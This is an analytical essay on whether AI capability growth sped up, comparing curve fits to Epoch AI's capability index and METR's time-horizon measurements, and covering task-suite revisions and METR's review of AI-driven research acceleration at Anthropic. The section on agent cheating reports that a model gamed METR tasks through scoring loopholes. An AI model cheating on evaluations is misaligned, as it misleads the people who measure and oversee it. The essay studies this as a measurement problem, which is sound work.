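Here $n$ is the number of models, $k$ is the number of adjustable quantities in the curve, and RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data. A lower BIC is better. The bend cuts the RSS from 237 to 138, which lowers the first term by 9.2. It also adds two quantities, a second slope and a date, which add $2\ln 17$, or 5.7, to the BIC. Overall, the BIC falls by about 3.5.

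Raising $e$ to half of that difference gives a rough Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the bend, meaning the data are about 5.7 times as probable under the bend as under the straight line. Someone who had thought the line four times as likely as the bend should now think the bend about 1.4 times as likely. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from its data, and the bend had the better BIC in about 80% of them.

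This shows that a bend fits the data better than a straight line, but Epoch AI left the comparison with a smooth curve for later work. Because it published the scores, other shapes are easy to fit to the same 17 models. In the next table, the BIC values for the straight line and the April bend are Epoch AI's, and the other three come from new fits.

| Shape | Adjustable quantities | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
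| Straight line | 2 | 237 | 50.4 |
| Parabola | 3 | 180 | 48.6 |
| Bend on the best date (April 2024) | 4 | 138 | 47.0 |
| Bend on 12 September 2024 | 3 | 159 | 46.5 |
| Separate lines before and from 12 September 2024 | 4 | 133 | 46.3 |

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The values in the last two rows treat this date as given, so they include no penalty for choosing it. Adding that penalty would raise both values by 2.8, making them slightly worse than the parabola's.

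The ECI data give reasonable support for some acceleration but very weak support for a break over a curve. The April bend has a Bayes factor of only about 2.2 over the parabola.

An analyst on the forum LessWrong fitted a straight line and a bent one to METR's time horizons, using only record-setting models, and the bent line again had the lower BIC. He then removed a random fifth of the models, refitted the bend and repeated this a few thousand times. A reader who had once worked on this kind of regression predicted that the date of the bend would vary by several months.

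For most samples, the estimated date moved less than that. Half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, with a median in late April. The latest 5% fell around 11 May or after, and the earliest 5% at the start of 2023 or before. But each sample contained four fifths of the models in the full set, so the samples resembled one another much more than independent sets of data would. For a well-behaved estimate, the true uncertainty is about twice the spread among such samples.

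The cluster also ends within days of 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. GPT-4o's horizon was only about nine minutes, and five weeks later Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 minutes. A bend just before these two models fits them well, so its date may depend heavily on them.

Epoch AI estimated that growth in METR's data sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The two estimated dates are based on the same measure but are about six months apart, one before the first reasoning models and one after.

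### A break before the first reasoning models

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, it is odd that two of the three estimates put it in April 2024, five months before o1-preview.

The true date may have been later than estimated. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ECI runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before o1-preview's release. The estimates could also be too early because both analyses fitted a bend, in which the two lines have to meet. If the record jumped in September 2024 and then rose more steeply, a bend can't reproduce the jump, so the steeper line has to start sooner to reach the higher level in time.

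The size of this effect can be estimated from Epoch AI's September 2026 update, which fitted separate lines to the ECI scores of reasoning models and other models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other and rises 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the lines cross 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A real jump in September could therefore look like a bend between February and September, even if nothing had changed in the spring.

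The second answer is that progress did speed up early, through RL that companies hadn't announced. People suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained this way, because it was unusually good at software engineering for a model without long reasoning. The updated version from October 2024 had a time horizon of 30 minutes on METR's first suite, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview. Early gains from RL would also fit with Amodei's remark in January 2025 that companies were still spending little on RL but getting huge gains from it.

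The ECI scores of the other non-reasoning models support this. The best score among them rose 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points in the twelve months to GPT-4.5. An average of 6 points a year hides this change, and reasoning models can't explain it because none are included in these scores. Unannounced RL is a plausible cause, but better training data could have had the same effect. The estimate of slow growth in the first year also depends on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain by about four or five points either way.

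A third answer is to split the models by type instead of looking for a date. The LessWrong analyst did this at a reader's suggestion. He thought the result was good evidence that chains of thought were responsible, but acknowledged that companies might have scaled up RL at the same time. The types are partly a matter of judgment, though. Epoch AI's update counts every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning except for seven named ones, and every later model as reasoning. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lot of RL, it may be in the wrong group. The split is also largely a split by date, because the two types overlap for less than six months and every model after February 2025 counts as reasoning.

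The second answer seems to explain the most, perhaps with some help from the first. RL could have begun to lengthen horizons in the spring of 2024 and then produced a further jump with o1. This fits both the one-time shift and the temporary boost. AI-assisted research fits less well, because the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding help could have made researchers faster, as Popst points out in a comment on the Alignment Forum. A smooth curve doesn't depend on a particular date, so uncertainty about the date doesn't count against it.

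### Why so few models can't settle the shape

Only record-setting models show how the best available AI has progressed, and there have been few of them. Epoch AI had 17 for the ECI, and Ge and colleagues had 15 for the time horizon. The early models are especially important for telling a break from a curve, because the two differ most before 2024. Only five of the 17 ECI models came out before then, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. GPT-3.5's interval, for example, runs from 104 to 122 points.

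The early record was also uneven. On METR's first task suite, the time horizon rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 a year later. It then rose to only 9.2 minutes with GPT-4o, before reaching 137 minutes with GPT-5.

| Period | Time between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 12 months | 3.8 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 months | 18 months |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 15 months | 3.8 months |

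The time horizon grew as fast in the year before GPT-4 as it did after GPT-4o. The apparent break in early 2024 is partly the end of a slow year that followed the unusually large step to GPT-4. If GPT-4 had come out six months later, or had been somewhat weaker, growth from 2022 to 2025 would look much more like a single line. These periods were chosen to bring out the contrast, so they don't show that the speed-up was an accident. The fast growth since GPT-4o has continued much longer than the earlier burst, which is better evidence of a lasting change than the date or sharpness of the bend.

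More data from the same period would help less than it might seem. Daily values, which Epoch AI used in two of its four versions, contain no more information than the models behind them. Including models that set no record adds data points, but many of these models are small or cheap, and their scores depend on what companies chose to release.

### Whether the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other

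Two measures that speed up in the same year are more convincing than one, if they don't share an error. A critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 thinks they may share one. Some tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its score on one-step tasks hardly changes, but its score on 20-step tasks rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement can therefore look like acceleration when models move from a test that separates them weakly to one that separates them sharply.

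From 2024 on, researchers published many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The critic estimates that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The ECI estimates each benchmark's sharpness and corrects for it, but the correction works only if scores on every benchmark rise along the same S-shaped curve, which the critic doubts.

METR's suite also combines sets of tasks of different lengths. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the original 170 tasks consisted of 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven research tasks of at least eight hours. The article suggests that the trend steepened as models moved from the first set to the second. The timing doesn't fit very well, though. GPT-4's horizon was already several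 minutes in March 2023, well past the boundary between those two sets and about a year before the estimated break.

Another possible distortion, Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, probably didn't create the bend in METR's trend. The best models crossed most of this range between GPT-4 and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their horizons could have lengthened quickly there with little real improvement. METR's method seems to have prevented this by assuming that difficulty rises evenly. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities and rescaled them, the results nearly matched METR's estimates.

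The critic calls his own evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML fits his account because it is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply and shows no acceleration, but it fits the RL account just as well. It is harder to dispute that both measures, like the mathematics index, rely heavily on coding and other work with checkable answers. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of faster progress on such work than of faster progress in general.

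A distorted scale also can't explain differences between models that attempted the same tasks at about the same time. On METR's first suite, OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9 minutes, while o1, released a month later, had a time horizon of 39 minutes.

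## How much of the speed-up comes from the measuring instrument

In January 2026, METR replaced its TH1 task suite with TH1.1 and re-measured 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. Comparing the two suites tests how much the speed-up depends on the choice of tasks. On both, time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the old seven-month doubling time, but about a third of the speed-up on TH1.1 doesn't appear on TH1.

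### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and added 73. The tasks it removed or edited mostly had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent cheat. It also revised its estimates of how long 26 tasks take humans. The table shows METR's results for some of the models and how the trend changed.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
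| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |

TH1.1 lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new models, so the trend line became steeper. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on TH1 and 6.5 times on TH1.1. GPT-4's lower estimate accounts for about four fifths of the difference.

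The new suite also made growth appear to speed up more over the long record. METR couldn't measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 again without major changes to the software that lets them use tools, so it combined their TH1 values with the TH1.1 values of later models. The overall doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the early part of the trend line became flatter and the later part steeper. Growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 was about 18% faster than growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on TH1, and about 47% faster on the combined record. If the new tasks would have lowered the oldest models' horizons as much as they lowered GPT-4's, the 47% figure would be about 34%. On that assumption, combining two scales accounts for a little under half of the increase from 18% to 47%.

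METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for selecting them. If the added short tasks happen to be hard for AI relative to how long they take humans, and the added long tasks happen to be easy, older models will score lower and newer models higher. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite but says it measures a slightly different quantity from the earlier one.

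The new doubling time since 2023 is within the TH1 interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weak evidence that the two versions agree. The interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas about two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1.

METR also changed the software that runs the agents. On the original tasks, this change alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270 minutes, which raised the measured growth between the two models from 31-fold to 45-fold. But on the new task suite, three models scored almost the same with either software, and METR attributes only a small share of the overall change to the software.

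Compared with a seven-month doubling time, growth since 2024 was about 1.95 times as fast on TH1 and 2.4 times as fast on TH1.1. The near-doubling therefore doesn't depend on the new suite, although the two suites could share errors because they have many tasks in common.

### The March 2026 correction

METR changed its estimates again on 3 March 2026, after finding a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme values. If the penalty makes METR's logistic curve too flat, the curve for a model that passes most of the tasks falls to 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the model's horizon. The strongest models are the most exposed to this error, which fits METR's finding that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

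The estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon appears to have fallen from about 14.5 hours to 12. This removes about 0.3 of a doubling from the growth between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which raises the average doubling time over that period only from 4.4 months to 4.5. An error of this size matters more over short periods. If one model's estimate was 20% too high and the estimate for a model released six months earlier was accurate, a true doubling time of 3.6 months would look like 3.1.

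### What happens near the ceiling

TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, compared with 14 in TH1, but METR has timed people on only five of the 31. The lengths of the others are estimates. The additional long tasks narrowed the interval around Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

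Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The gap between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months of growth at the recent pace. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

Adding longer tasks to the suite is expensive. Its hardest tasks take people about 30 hours. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers could do it only by leaving their jobs.

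A simplified suite shows how much a single task can change the measured horizon. Suppose the horizon depends only on 31 tasks that each take a person 12 hours, and success follows the formula $p = h/(h+t)$ from the first section. A model that passes 16 tasks has a horizon of 12.8 hours, one that passes 21 has a horizon of 25 hours, and one that passes 26 has a horizon of 62 hours. Passing all 31 makes the horizon infinite. One more lucky pass raises the horizon by 14% for the model with 16 passes and by 30% for the model with 26.

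Errors in task times near the ceiling can also bias the trend. Suppose the horizon really doubles every 3.6 months, or about 1.7 times in six months. If the best models move during those six months from tasks with accurate human times to tasks whose estimated times are twice the true times, the measured horizon gains an extra doubling, and the doubling time appears to be 2.3 months. If the estimates are half the true times, the measured horizon loses a doubling, and the doubling time appears to be nine months. Steady growth could therefore look like sustained acceleration or a fading boost.

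Broken tasks make growth look smaller than it is. Suppose faulty scoring makes two of the 31 tasks in the simplified suite impossible. A model with a true horizon of 12 hours would then measure 10.5 hours, and a model with a true horizon of 120 hours would measure 68. The tenfold increase would look like a 6.5-fold one, and no model could score above 174 hours.

Corrections to the human times also tend to change AI models' horizons more than the rate at which they grow. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed little. This is more reassuring about the long trend than about the last few models, whose horizons depend on the tasks METR knows least about.

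### When an agent cheats

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, had a time horizon of 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR normally runs each task six times and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several people review the suspicious attempts before METR settles the scores.

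Attempts in which the agent cheated are hard to score. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, since it might have been able to do the work honestly. Leaving them out avoids both problems, but then the result depends on the tasks where the agent didn't cheat, which may be easier than the rest.

An invented example shows how these choices can produce such a wide range. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, cheating in five and failing honestly in one. If cheating counts as failure, the agent's success rate is 40%, and the same formula gives a horizon of about 11 hours. Leaving out the five cheating attempts raises the success rate to 80% and the horizon to 64 hours. Counting them as successes raises the rate to 90% and the horizon to 144 hours.

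If the best horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it should have grown from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to between 25 and 30 hours in June. An estimate of 11 hours would suggest that growth had stopped, and one of 71 hours would suggest a doubling time of less than two months. METR didn't consider these estimates robust, so they shouldn't count as evidence for any of the three readings.

### The speed-up at 80% reliability

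The 80% time horizon is about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so it is further from the ceiling. If the recent growth came mainly from uncertain results on the longest tasks, it should be weaker at 80% than at 50%. METR describes the two trends as very similar.

The next table compares the 50% and 80% horizons for four models. The o3 and GPT-5 values are from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The 80% value for Claude Mythos Preview is from Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, and its 50% value is METR's rough estimate at the limit of the suite. The first three models' values are from TH1.

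| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | about 16 hours | about 4 hours | 4 |

Both horizons grew about 16-fold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, which is four doublings in a little over a year. The speed-up appears at 80% too. Naam puts the 80% horizon at a few seconds in early 2020. If that means two to five seconds, it doubled about every seven or eight months until Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every three and a half months afterwards.

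The speed-up appeared later in the 80% horizon than in the 50% horizon, though. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the 50% horizon doubled about every four and a half months, while the 80% horizon took more than seven months to double. In August 2025, the 80% horizon alone still showed no change from the old trend. The new suite accounts for part of the faster growth since then, but switching suites raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by only 55%, whereas the best model's 80% horizon rose nearly tenfold from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview.

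METR reads both horizons from one fitted curve, so they are less independent than they look. Their ratio is $4^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the curve's slope, so they grow at the same rate whenever the slope stays constant. Their similar growth rates show that agents became more reliable on short tasks as they improved on long ones, but they aren't a second measurement with different tasks.

Many jobs require more than 80% reliability, and Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* suggests that the standard for real work is often 95% or higher. With a slope of 1, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about three minutes at 95%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that nobody has data at 95% or 99% and that growth may not continue at those levels. METR expects similar growth, but says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many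 more very short tasks and that a few broken ones could spoil the result.

### Other kinds of work

All of these comparisons use automatically scored tasks. If RL caused the speed-up, the horizon on other work may have grown more slowly.

METR compared time horizons across different fields in July 2025. It found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons themselves differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The comparison is some evidence against a trend confined to software. It is weaker evidence about tasks without clear answers, because calculating a horizon requires scoring each attempt as a definite success or failure. It also doesn't establish whether every field sped up in 2024, since two fields can have similar average growth over several years even if only one changed pace.

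Work without automatic scoring is often harder for agents. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. Nathan Witkin adds in Transformer that METR's tasks involve no cooperation or competition with other agents, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes, all of which Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged.

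Agents have shorter time horizons on messy work than on clean, checkable work, but their horizons need not grow more slowly there. If messiness always cuts the horizon to a tenth, the doubling time stays the same, and agents reach any given horizon on messy work about 3.3 doublings later, or about a year at the recent pace. The speed-up would be specific to checkable work only if the gap between clean and messy work were widening.

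### What OpenAI's and Google's own tasks show

Naam argues that the gap between AI agents' time horizons on benchmarks and in real work is widening. Using data on the tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google give to agents, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He cites the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October 2026 as evidence that the gap is widening.

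The chart Google DeepMind published with Gemini Argon covers only one period, so it gives no growth rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers January to July. Its November update extends the record to October and gives success rates for tasks of two lengths. Fitting METR's curve to those rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives the horizons in the last two rows below.

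| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data show fairly fast growth in the 50% time horizon and very slow growth in the 80% time horizon, because the fitted curve flattened as success on the longer tasks nearly tripled.

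An 80% horizon calculated from these two rates is sensitive to small changes in them, because it requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If success on the shorter tasks in October had been 50% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time would have been less than five months. Success rates for tasks of 10 to 60 minutes would give a much more reliable estimate.

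Real requests also fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as when a researcher asks for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool breaks. If 15% of tasks fail this way, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 1, that lowers its 80% horizon from a quarter to one sixteenth of its 50% horizon on the tasks it could do. If 20% or more fail this way, the agent has no 80% horizon. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, and says the uncertainty doesn't much affect his conclusions.

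Much of the 33-fold gap in level may come from whose working times are used. METR times people who are new to a project, and they can take 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced researchers, adjusting for this difference would reduce the gap to about two- to sevenfold. Naam accepts that the choice of people might account for a factor of ten, but considers the remaining gap too large to ignore.

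OpenAI's task lengths are also uncertain. The September report used estimates of how long each task would take a person, and an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, whereas METR's agents get no such help.

According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed what they delegate as the models improved. The success rates overstate progress if researchers learned to choose tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they began to delegate harder tasks of the same length. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

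Agents at OpenAI don't always do better on work that is easier to check. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. Code is easier to test automatically than a written message, yet agents did worse on it here, perhaps because the coding tasks were harder or because people judged the messages leniently.

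Rodriguez notes that the faster progress METR found at Anthropic was only on tasks that are easy to measure. That result and slow growth on real research tasks could both be accurate. Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't compare its progress on the two kinds of task.

Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as a forecast of how much research an agent can take over. It is much weaker evidence about the 2024 speed-up, because OpenAI's published record begins in January 2026 and doesn't cover the slower period before the speed-up.

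## Whether a second acceleration began in late 2025

If the pace changed only once, in 2024, every leading model since then should lie close to a single straight line. Sustained acceleration predicts a further speed-up. That would count against the one-time shift, and even more against the temporary boost, which predicts slower growth from 2026. The evidence from 2026 seems contradictory. The best public models have stayed close to a straight line since September 2024, but METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

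### The public record since September 2024

Epoch AI found that the record score on the ECI has risen in a straight line since OpenAI's first reasoning models, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Thirteen reasoning models set records, from o1-mini at 136.6 points to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. All are within 2.2 points of the line, about the size of the error in a single score.

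A straight line can fit well even if the pace changed somewhat. To check for a change, the table shows new fits to Epoch AI's scores in which the slope is allowed to change on 1 October 2025, the month METR gives for the change at Anthropic. The last column gives the Bayes factor in favour of a change in slope, calculated from the BIC as before.

| Models included | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio | Bayes factor |
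|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 record-setters | 12.5 | 16.9 | 1.35 | 2 |
| All except o1-mini | 10.3 | 17.8 | 1.7 | 65 |

With all 13 models, the pace rises by about a third, but the evidence for any rise is weak. The evidence looks strong if o1-mini is left out, because the record jumped six points in the three months from o1-mini to o1 and then rose more slowly for most of 2025. Including that early jump makes the whole period look straighter. There is no good reason to think o1-mini's score is wrong, since o1-preview, released on the same day, scored about a point lower. Leaving it out makes sense only if those three months are treated as part of the arrival of reasoning models rather than the trend that followed. So Epoch AI's straight line is a fair description of the record, but it doesn't rule out a moderate speed-up in late 2025.

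METR's time horizons show no such speed-up through February 2026. On TH1.1, the horizon doubled about every 2.9 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, and about every 3.4 months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. This is also weak evidence, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, easily includes the horizons expected with and without a speed-up. Starting from GPT-5, a constant doubling time of 3.6 months gives 11 hours in February 2026, while a pace 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 gives 23 hours.

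Fithian found that difficulty stays flat across tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes. This can't have produced or hidden a change in late 2025, because the best models' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by the end of 2024.

### METR's new task suite

By the spring of 2026, TH1.1 could no longer measure the best models, so measuring later growth required TH2, the suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that were more open-ended and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

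That result favours the one-time shift over the temporary boost, because growth on these tasks hadn't dropped back to the old pace. It is weaker evidence for or against sustained acceleration, because a gently bending curve also looks exponential over a year or two, and the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. If METR overestimated those times by more for longer tasks, growth would look too fast. If it underestimated them, a real acceleration could look like steady exponential growth.

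METR has published one comparison of curve shapes, in its 2025 paper, and cites it on its web page of current estimates to explain why it fits an exponential trend. For models released from early 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fit much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola. METR also rejected an S-curve, because it had seen no slowdown and because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. The comparison is evidence against a steep hyperbola before 2025. It can't show whether the pace changed afterwards, and it didn't include gentler curves like those Epoch AI and Moss found hard to distinguish from a line.

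The update also tested work that requires judgment. Besides asking models to design evaluations, METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. These results measure how well models perform, not how fast they are improving, but they limit what we can conclude from an exponential trend on checkable tasks, because the research that AI would have to speed up includes choosing which experiment to run.

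### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's other evidence comes from unreleased models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens but didn't pay METR.

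The estimate that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI. Its 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only statistical error under one method of analysis. Varying the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

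The estimate rose as newer models were added. thezvi reports that it was at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 in a later system card for a Haiku model. It reached 1.9 when METR included recent internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Continuing acceleration would produce a rising estimate, but the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty.

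According to thezvi, METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evaluators are therefore unlikely to have simply found what they were looking for.

#### Compute, AI and other causes

METR had good grounds for ruling out faster growth in training compute. It had seen Anthropic's compute records, and a change large enough to matter would be hard to miss. If benchmark scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow about 14-fold a year for scores to rise 1.9 times as fast. If better algorithms accounted for half of the earlier progress, and algorithmic progress hadn't sped up, compute would have to grow almost 50-fold a year.

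This rules out training compute as the cause, but not the compute a company uses to run experiments or to run the agents that help its researchers. Either of those could have grown faster. The effect of the compute used for agents is hard to separate from AI's own contribution, because agents can't contribute without compute.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which leaves little for other causes. Progress became 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI would account for 0.72 of that 0.9 increase. Without AI's help, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. But METR also thought that other factors had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share grew over time. Both judgments can be right if something else raised the pace first and AI's help later replaced or added to it.

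Better pretraining is one candidate for such a factor. The ability of OpenAI's models to predict text after pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but thezvi notes that it began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2. If pretraining recovered at several companies around the same time, progress could have sped up for a while without any feedback from AI. OpenAI's data can't show whether this happened at Anthropic.

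The interviews suggested that AI mostly assisted researchers instead of replacing them. In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice their figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

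#### The missing evidence

METR tentatively found no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data in the next year. Its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, which is unfortunate because whether the acceleration lasts depends more on bottlenecks than on anything else in the report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways, and that the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw it were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check,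 but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

Anthropic's estimates give some support to METR's figure. In August, the company estimated in its public risk report that AI sped up its research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

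KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version had understated the acceleration. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two assessments use largely the same internal data, so their agreement is stronger evidence that METR read the data correctly than that the data measure progress well.

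METR acknowledged that growth may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, before October 2025, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Epoch AI's scores offer a partial check. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year, close to the overall record's 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth in the comparison period therefore doesn't look slow next to other companies' progress.

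### Claude Mythos Preview: a jump or a new slope

Much of the argument over a second acceleration is about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. If Mythos was a one-time jump, later models should fall on a line parallel to the old trend but higher. If it was an early point on a steeper line, the gap between new models and the old trend should keep widening.

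A one-off jump could happen if a company started training a much larger class of model, gained some ability at once, and then improved later models of that class at the usual pace. thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that ability jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept improving at the same rate, although he was always sceptical of that account. Marcus, citing a graph by Naam, argues that Mythos wasn't even far above the trend on the ECI.

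Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's public models rose by a trend of 13.2 points a year before October 2025. The next table extends that trend and compares it with the scores of the main models Anthropic released afterwards.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Old trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 149.4 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 152.0 | +3.0 |
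| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 154.6 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 156.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 156.5 | +6.0 |
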